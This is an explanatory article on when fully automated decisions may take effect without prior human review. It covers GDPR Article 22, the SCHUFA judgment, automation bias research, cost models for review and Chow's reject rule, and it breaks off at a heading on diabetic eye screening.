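# When fully automated decisions can be justified without human review

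## What a decision without human review is

Automated decision-making uses software to choose an outcome for a person or a physical process and put it into effect. Cars and railways depend on it for safety, banks use it to approve or decline payments and loans, and public agencies use it to assess claims for benefits. The software can be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries require a person to review such decisions when they seriously affect people, but regulators, courts and scholars disagree about which decisions can go without review.

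Few people object to an automatic emergency brake. The car's sensors measure the distance to an obstacle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, the software applies the brakes. Nobody approves the braking first because there is no time to do so before the crash.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to apply for jobs and attend interviews in return for income support. Officials once had to cut or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to do so. A 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first, but AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that 964 people lost their payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024. Nobody had updated the "predominantly automated" system to include the new step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers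 had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the cancellations unlawful, and in the release for *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* he described their likely impact as "profound, if not catastrophic". He also recorded 45 automated cancellations under a separate section of the same Act.

Both systems acted alone, and either could act wrongly. But engineers can test the braking software on a track before they sell the car, because whether a car is about to hit something is a question of physics. Somebody has to find out and weigh the facts of a job seeker's life to judge whether that person had a good reason to miss an interview. There was time for this, since an official could have spent a day on each file without endangering anyone. A cancelled payment can also leave a person without money for rent, whereas needless braking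 is usually over in seconds.

Even strong advocates of human review accept that it has limits. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 250 organisations and experts have endorsed (Rotenberg, 2018), include a right to "a final determination made by a person". But The Public Voice, the civil-society coalition behind the guidelines, concedes in the accompanying explanatory memorandum that a prior human decision would often be impossible or impractical for an autonomous vehicle.

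### Automated, solely automated, reviewed

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a physical process that software selects and puts into effect. It is a solely automated decision if no person has a real influence on the outcome before it takes effect. The Article 29 Working Party, which until 2018 brought together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, used a similar formula. It defined automated decision-making as the ability to decide "by technological means without human involvement", in the words that IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* quotes. (The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's main privacy law.)

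Prior review means that a person examines the individual case before the decision takes effect. Later review means that a person examines it afterwards, usually because the person affected asks. Only prior review counts when classifying whether a decision legally has meaningful human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), updated in March 2026, gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result, so the ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement.

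Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The ICO does not count designing the system, since that work was finished before the case arose, or only entering the data. It also excludes spot checks, because the decisions that aren't picked go unreviewed.

The ICO interprets "decision" broadly, but excludes the automatic application of a simple rule that a person has already set. In its view, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its choice in advance, and the till that rejects other cards merely applies it. On this reading, an emergency brake falls outside data protection law because its software reaches no conclusion about a person. Data protection law covers automated decisions about benefits but not emergency brakes, which fall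 under other laws, so it is an incomplete guide to when machines may act alone.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI policy usually classify human involvement by the person's position relative to the running system. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list three arrangements: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. An individual case can go unreviewed under any of them.

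When a person is in the loop, the software suggests a decision in each case and the person validates or corrects it before anything happens, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026). Whether the person actually reviews each case depends on the workload, and someone with too much to read can approve every case without examining any of them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which would mean reading and analysing about 21 pages a minute.

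A person on the loop watches the system and, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), steps in only when necessary. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend this arrangement for financial fraud detection. They also give an example from clinical trials, in which software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on those it cannot handle, such as reports with coding discrepancies or doubts about the cause. The arrangement is weakest when the software gets a case wrong without registering any difficulty, because no one sees the reports it does not pass on. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own capabilities. Even a system that detects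 high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in an explicit way to hand the case over.

A person in command sets the system's aims and can switch it off. This authority applies to the system as a whole and doesn't involve reviewing individual cases. Switching the system off prevents further decisions but leaves earlier ones in place. The Australian agencies had this authority over their software the whole time it was unlawfully cancelling payments.

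Writers do not use the terms for human oversight consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić define human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which most writers would call human-in-the-loop. The label is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a given case. Knowing who looked at the case, when, and with what power to change the result is more informative.

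### Why a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives organisations a motive to put a person's name on an automated result, because it restricts decisions with serious effects only if they are solely automated. PANELFIT, a European project on data protection guidance, quotes the Working Party's advice for organisations that cannot rely on consent, a contract or a law. Under that advice, they should either not proceed or significantly increase the level of human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated. The cheapest way to appear to increase human intervention is to hire someone to approve results without reviewing them.

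The Working Party anticipated this, writing in a passage the AEPD reproduces that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if the person responsible has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The idea has spread beyond Europe. The regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, ADGM, also rejects the "token gesture" and tells organisations that reviewers must not "routinely" apply what the system recommends.

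The AEPD breaks the test down into questions that an inspector could put to a workplace:

- Does the reviewer have the power to alter the outcome? A prison officer who carries out a parole decision based partly on an algorithm's prediction of reoffending can change neither the prediction nor the decision.
- Does the reviewer understand the subject and the system? To dispute an automated diagnosis takes a health professional in the relevant specialty.
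- Is the reviewer free to disagree? An employer may cap the number of decisions that staff can dispute, or make life harder for those who do.
- Does the reviewer have the means? These include enough time for each case, workable tools, and information that the software left out. The procedure must also let the reviewer step in before the effects arrive, which may be impossible if the decision is whether someone can board a flight.

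The grading of British school examinations in 2020 failed on the first of these points. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but, as the EDPS notes, had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

A reviewer who can disagree but seldom does is harder to judge. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool named HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a case of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. It calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. It recommends that, by default, an organisation treat a system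 as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and states that it is not claiming every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker.

A high rate of agreement between an officer and the software does not by itself show whether a human reviewed the decisions. An officer who always follows the software may be accepting its output without checking, or may be checking each case carefully and finding the software right. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, which is why the regulators' tests focus on the conditions under which reviewers work, and why the ICO tells organisations to record how the person took part. Whether reviewers who work under good conditions catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

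### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a number and another acts on it, and each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them,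 and it added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the credit score, but Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was unclear whether a score could be a decision. The CJEU held that it can. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. For the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Producing the score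 is itself the automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

The Court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step, and the bank's refusal as the sole decision, would leave a gap in legal protection. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, so OQ could not demand from it the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not have that information because it never saw how SCHUFA calculated the score.

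If the score itself is the decision, a loan officer who later signs the refusal does not make it a human decision. But the Court set no threshold for how strongly the second organisation must rely on the score. It was enough here that the bank refused loans in "almost all cases" where the score was low. The judgment leaves open whether the same would apply to a bank that departed from low scores in, say, a third of cases. The case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

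Other kinds of influence may still fall outside Article 22. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that the category of solely automated decisions misses most uses of software in public administration, where it influences officials' decisions without replacing the officials. Her leading example is a tool the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Applicants with a higher risk rating faced more scrutiny. The Home Office replied that it used the tool "only to allocate applications, not to decide them", a defence much like SCHUFA's. Even on the Court's broad reading, it is uncertain whether Article 22 would cover such a tool, because a risk level that determines how closely an official looks at an application does not dictate the result the way a failing credit score does.

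### The default rule and the four criteria

Many laws restrict solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits them in principle, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The rule comes from a 1995 directive, and Palmiotto traces it to a fear that full automation would harm human dignity and let officials and companies abdicate responsibility. Legal effects include fines, tax assessments and the refusal of a benefit or visa. The ICO counts the automatic refusal of online credit as similarly significant, and warns that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify too. The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make such decisions if they provide safeguards and observe restrictions, notably on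 sensitive data.

Proposals to exempt a system from prior review draw on four criteria:

1. The system is narrow, meaning that it has a bounded range of inputs, a fixed set of actions and a testable standard of correctness.
2. A rule of law permits this kind of decision without a person and sets conditions for it.
3. A body that neither builds nor operates the system audits it against stated requirements.
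4. People still review rights determinations, which are decisions that grant, refuse or withdraw something a person is legally entitled to, or that affect the person as seriously.

The criteria come from different sources, and whether a system must meet all four is in dispute. The first has a partial precedent in the ICO's view that a machine applying a rule fixed in advance makes no decision of its own. The second appears in Article 22, but only as one of three alternatives, so a company with a valid contract or explicit consent needs no authorising law. The Universal Guidelines state the fourth most broadly, giving everyone the right to a human determination. The third is in some tension with the fourth. The scholar Ben Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and he proposes institutional oversight as the central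 mechanism instead. On that view, scrutiny of the whole system would replace much of the individual review that the fourth criterion requires.

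## What human review adds and what it costs

People who want a human to review automated decisions usually expect the reviewer to catch the software's errors. The argument for exempting some systems also starts from the premise that prior review is worth having because it removes errors. If reviewers miss many errors and add some of their own, then for some decisions review will remove too few errors to justify its drawbacks, and those decisions should take effect without it.

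Each step can be challenged. How many errors reviewers catch depends on who they are and how they work, and catching errors may not be the only reason to have reviewers.

### Putting a price on review

Suppose software decides many similar cases and a person checks each result before it takes effect. The software gets a share *e* of the cases wrong. The reviewer catches a share *s* of those errors but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outcomes. A wrong outcome costs *c*, and reviewing a case costs *r*, which includes the cost of the delay. Prior review pays when

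*e·s·c* − (1 − *e*)·*f·c* > *r*

The left-hand side is what the reviewer saves by correcting errors, minus what the reviewer loses by spoiling correct outcomes, averaged over all cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and each wrong outcome costs 1,000 euros. Correcting errors saves 10 euros a case (0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000). If the reviewer also overturns 1% of the correct outcomes, this costs 9.80 euros a case (0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000), leaving a net gain of 0.20 euros. At a wage of 36 euros an hour, that pays for 20 seconds of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer overturns only 0.2% of the correct outcomes, the loss drops to 1.96 euros and the net gain rises to about 8 euros, enough for 13 minutes.

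A small change in *f* matters so much because correct outcomes outnumber errors by 49 to 1. Even if review took no time or money, this reviewer would have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong outcome as a correct one to do more good than harm. The more accurate the software, the better a reviewer has to be at telling its errors from its correct results. The figure would be 9 if the software were wrong in 10% of cases, and 999 if it were wrong in one case in a thousand.

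The formula leaves out who bears the errors. An agency pays its reviewers, but most of the loss from a wrongly refused benefit falls on the applicant, so an agency that considers only its own budget will set *c* too low. Adding up costs also hides whether the errors keep falling on the same group, and it treats 1,000 euros as the same loss to a bank as to someone with no savings. A missed error and a wrongly overturned outcome may also have different costs, though an analyst can allow for that by using two values of *c*.

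Prior review adds less when later review can reverse a wrong outcome. It then prevents only the harm people suffer before the reversal and any harm the reversal fails to repair, though this may still be a lot. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for later review, and that a remedy can be slow to arrive.

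Finally, somebody has to know which outcomes were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect this to be difficult or even impossible for many decisions. A lender that refuses an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. In such cases, the formula still shows what information each side would need, but it can't be used to reach an answer without that information.

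### How many errors reviewers catch

Automation bias lowers *s*. It can make a reviewer miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested rating was wrong, regardless of experience.

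Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led experts to abandon correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

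Reviewers also avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where intervening would have helped most.

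Reviewers can miss errors even when they have no recommendation to defer to. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without revealing the software's verdict. The volunteers caught false matches, but they were less likely to catch those that had passed a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer false matches through, but those that remain have the highest similarity scores and were also harder for people to detect. Raising the threshold therefore lowers both *e* and *s*, and each reduction makes review less valuable.

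The experiment is only a rough guide to how a border officer would perform. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs at each threshold, which makes the volunteers look worse than they would on a typical false match. On the other hand, the volunteers had no time limit, and nine of the twelve pairs each saw showed different people. False matches are rare at a real checkpoint, and an officer who hardly ever sees one may stop looking for them.

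Some groups avoid automation bias much better than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that did used workers from Amazon's crowdworking site, who had no stake in the task and often knew little about it. One task was to predict whether a criminal would reoffend.

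*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. An organisation can therefore raise *s* by choosing its reviewers well, but it is unlikely to reach 100%, since the radiologists and pathologists were experts too and still followed wrong advice.

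### When reviewers make decisions worse

Reviewers who distrust the software can do harm by overturning correct outcomes. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often detain defendants before trial when an algorithm recommends release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But an average over all reviewers can hide the good ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 2025 study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

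*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

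About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

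The warning made no difference, as the professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but as a group they earned no more than those without AI.

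Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Either way, the reviewers rejected advice that would have helped and were still influenced by the generic AI's discrimination. The experiment also shows why the cost formula needs an agreed standard of error. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% on the researchers' own data), so a reviewer who overrode it to avoid discriminating might lower *e* as measured by fairness but raise it as measured by predictive accuracy.

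In a University of Washington experiment, people choosing job candidates to interview mirrored the bias in AI suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

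Whether to exempt a system depends on a narrower comparison, between the software alone and the software with a reviewer. In experiments where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

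| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the software, while people who are bad at it override the software in the wrong cases. If so, the first thing to find out is whether a proposed reviewer, working alone, would do better than the software.

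These results come from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the software probably outperforms people more often now. It is less clear how well laboratory results carry over to workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on artificial verification tasks and proxy measures. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, objects to drawing general conclusions from "highly stylised experiments and simulations", although he accepts that studies have consistently failed to find that oversight improves performance.

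### Green's critique

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A token reviewer is enough to escape a restriction on solely automated decisions. Officials with discretion tend to override the software in the wrong cases. Policies that require meaningful oversight rely on explanations of the software's output and on reviewers who weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

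The EDPS is also sceptical of explanations. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk, as long as the score informed the sentence without determining it. Green argues that if judges may use the score only for sentences they would have passed anyway, they have no reason to look at it. If the score does change sentences, its errors and biases affect those sentences too, and the judge's discretion is unlikely to remove them.

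He also complains that oversight policies make officials feel safe adopting bad software. The EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect a person to catch its defects. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. If organisations test less because they expect human review, *e* rises, but the cost formula treats it as fixed.

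Advocates of exemption can cite Green's evidence, but he says governments should not abandon human oversight and rely on software alone. If policymakers would trust an algorithm only with frequent human overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight they propose, with evidence that the oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they start.

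The cost formula only compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, so it cannot replace this step. If both the software and its reviewers are poor, review may not be worth paying for under the formula, but the agency still has no good reason to let the software decide. Weak reviewers are a reason to exempt software from review only if it is good enough to run alone.

### What reviewers need

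Defenders of review can reply that many reviewers fail because their employers make it hard for them to succeed. The EDPS lists conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. These conditions largely match the AEPD's questions about power, information and freedom to disagree. The EDPS also says that reviewers need intentions that fit the role.

Poland's public employment services met few of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 they used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

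Australia's Robodebt scheme was not well intentioned. From 2016 to 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review. We can't tell from either case how many errors staff would have caught with enough time and their managers' support.

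Better conditions should raise *s* and lower *f*, but they also raise *r*, since careful review takes longer. More time will not help much if reviewers start from the software's answer. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore proposes that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. When there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, the paper would let the machine act within preset limits instead of queuing the case for a person.

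The same paper recommends mixing known errors into the reviewers' workload and measuring how many they catch. This would help show whether officers who nearly always agree with the software are still checking, since only an officer who checks each case will reject the planted errors. It would also keep reviewers in practice. However, someone has to create errors realistic enough to pass for real ones and keep them from affecting anybody.

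The EU's AI Act requires much less evidence. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls on the companies that develop the systems, although the workplaces that use them also contribute to the bias. They also ask whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

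Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an auditor with a checklist could confirm that a reviewer had received training and a stop button without learning whether the reviewer was effective. An auditor could instead watch reviewers at work and count the errors they detect and correctly override. Such tests need specialists, may not transfer from one workplace to another, and may need repeating whenever the software or the staff changes.

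Without such tests, whether to keep reviewers depends on who bears the burden of proof. Walter (2023) argues that people should monitor AI only where someone has proven that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Taken literally, this would remove reviewers from every system on which nobody has tested them, including systems whose errors do the most damage. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, would keep the reviewers and have organisations assess their competence and performance in the same impact assessments that cover the software. Levitina's rule is safer when *c* is high, provided that organisations act on the results instead of keeping reviewers they find ineffective.

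### Responsibility and blame

Even a reviewer who corrects few errors may be worth having for other reasons. Goldenfein notes that writers on oversight also want oversight to preserve human agency and establish who is responsible. Some people also think a human decision respects a person's dignity in a way an automated one cannot, whether or not it is more accurate.

Reviewers can also reveal faults in the system. If they keep overturning the same kind of outcome, the software probably has a defect, and fixing it lowers *e* for every later case. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that AI systems let overseers feed back what they learn. This is a strong reason to have people review some cases, but they don't necessarily have to review every case or do so before the decision takes effect. An organisation can find a recurring fault by reviewing a random sample, which costs much less than reviewing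 every case.

A named reviewer must explain the decision to the person affected and answer for it. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they could have changed the outcome. Green argues that oversight policies shift accountability from the agency leaders and vendors who shape a system to frontline staff who have little control over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a powerless reviewer takes the blame for a failure and protects the faulty system, which stays in use. A Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides could have been blamed in this way if a job seeker had complained about a wrong category.

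The same paper relates the problem to how much the person can contribute. A driver using a route planner may only be able to accept or reject a single route, may choose from several, or may work with the software from the choice of destination onwards. More interaction makes it easier to explain how the final route came about, but harder to say whether the person or the machine is responsible for it. A single sign-off makes it clear who approved the result, but that person may know little about how the software reached it. Organisations that add a reviewer mainly to have someone accountable are likely to choose the sign-off, because it is cheap and records the reviewer's name.

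Levitina notes that under the EU's GDPR, the organisation that controls the data processing remains responsible for its automated decisions. If it removes a reviewer who had no power over the outcome, it still answers to the person affected and can no longer blame an employee who signed the decision.

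## When a system is narrow enough

An organisation that removes the human reviewer needs to know how often the software will be wrong on its own. Developers estimate this by running the software on sample cases, and the estimate holds only if later cases resemble the sample. The argument for exempting narrow systems from review starts from this condition. Testers can try most of what a system will ever do if it handles a limited range of situations and has only a few possible responses, but they have to guess at most of the behaviour of a system without those limits.

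### Four properties of a narrow system

A narrow system has bounded inputs, a fixed set of actions, a standard of correctness that someone can check afterwards, and stable conditions of use.

A system's inputs are bounded if its designers have specified which cases it accepts and the system detects cases outside that range. The specification is of little use without detection. Software trained to tell healthy retinas from diseased ones may label a photograph of a shoe healthy or diseased with high confidence, unless a separate check rejects the image first. If the check works, testers can concentrate on the permitted range, because the system won't decide other cases.

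A fixed set of actions limits how a system can go wrong. An emergency brake can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should, so testers can count both errors and estimate the harm each does. They could never list all the mistakes that software writing letters to patients could make.

Testers need a standard of correctness to count errors, and the standard depends on what the software automates. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three kinds of automation. The first applies rules that people have written down, such as the conditions for a benefit, and testers can compare its results with the rules. The second learns to imitate people's informal judgements, as essay-grading programs do. Testers can measure how closely such a program matches human graders, but the graders may have been wrong. The third kind finds patterns in data that predict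 an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and testers can wait to see whether the prediction comes true, at least for borrowers who got a loan.

Conditions of use are stable if the people, equipment and surroundings stay much as they were in the test. This mattered when Google tried its eye-screening software in clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reported that the software rejected 21% of about 1,800 photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses had taken some of them in rooms that were too bright. The software did detect the problem, but the affected patients faced a trip to a specialist elsewhere.

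Narrowness is a matter of degree, because a system can have only some of these properties. A narrower system is not always better, since limiting the inputs can exclude the fact that matters most. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of software that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. An official who met the applicant would have seen that the answer was misleading, but the software had no field to record this.

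### Narrow, simple, accurate, harmless

Narrow systems can be complicated inside. A neural network that grades retinal photographs performs millions of calculations that no doctor could follow, but it does only one task on one kind of image. By contrast, no one could test whether software correctly followed a simple instruction like "Dismiss any employee who behaves unreasonably", because people disagree about what counts as unreasonable.

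Narrow systems can also be inaccurate. Tossing a coin to choose between two outcomes is about as narrow as a procedure can get, but it picks the right one only by chance. Narrowness makes errors easier to find, but only if somebody looks. The British Post Office's Horizon software had the limited job of keeping branch accounts, and its faults contributed to the conviction of hundreds of postmasters for theft or fraud over 20 years. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites the case as an example of buggy automation.

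Horizon also shows that a narrow system can do great harm. The harm depends on how people use the result, and an accounting error is serious if a prosecutor treats it as evidence of theft. Narrowness therefore can't justify an exemption from human review by itself, but it lets an organisation test whether the software is accurate enough, given the harm its errors would do.

### Referring the doubtful cases

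A system can abstain on some of the cases it accepts, deciding only those in which its confidence exceeds a threshold and referring the rest to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold for machines that read printed characters, most fully in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose the software thinks its preferred outcome has a probability *p* of being right. A wrong outcome again costs *c*, and referring the case costs *d*. Under Chow's rule, the software should decide only if

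(1 − *p*)·*c* < *d*

The left-hand side is the expected cost of an error. The condition is equivalent to *p* > 1 − *d*/*c*, so the threshold rises as the cost of an error increases relative to that of a referral.

Suppose a wrong outcome costs 1,000 euros and a referral costs 30 euros. The software should then decide a case only if it is more than 97% confident. If it is 99% confident in 9,000 of 10,000 cases and 90% confident in the rest, it should decide the 9,000, at an expected cost of 10 euros each, and refer the other 1,000, because deciding those would have an expected cost of 100 euros each.

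This works only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 99% of the cases in which it is 99% confident. If it is right in only 95% of those cases, each one costs 50 euros on average, and the software should have referred them too. The table gives the total cost of the 10,000 cases in euros.

| Policy | Well calibrated | Right in only 95% of the "99%" cases |
|---|---|---|
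| Software decides every case | 190,000 | 550,000 |
| A person decides every case | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Chow's rule | 120,000 | 480,000 |

Chow's rule is by far the cheapest policy when the software's confidence is well calibrated. With bad calibration, it costs 180,000 euros more than sending every case to a person. The software still refers the same 1,000 cases, so nobody can detect the problem from the number of referrals. Someone has to compare the software's confidence with actual outcomes.

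A system can also lose its good calibration when conditions change. A lender's software may be trained on data from a good year, when 99% of borrowers with a certain record repaid. In a recession more of these borrowers lose their jobs and default, but their records look the same when they apply, so the software still gives them a 99% chance of repaying.

The cost of a referral is also easy to underestimate. If the 30 euros covers only the reviewer's time and the delay, and the reviewer gets 5% of the referred cases wrong, the full cost is 80 euros and the threshold should fall to 92%. The reviewer's error rate may be high because the referred cases are the hard ones, as it was for the volunteers in the face recognition experiment.

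### Screening for diabetic eye disease

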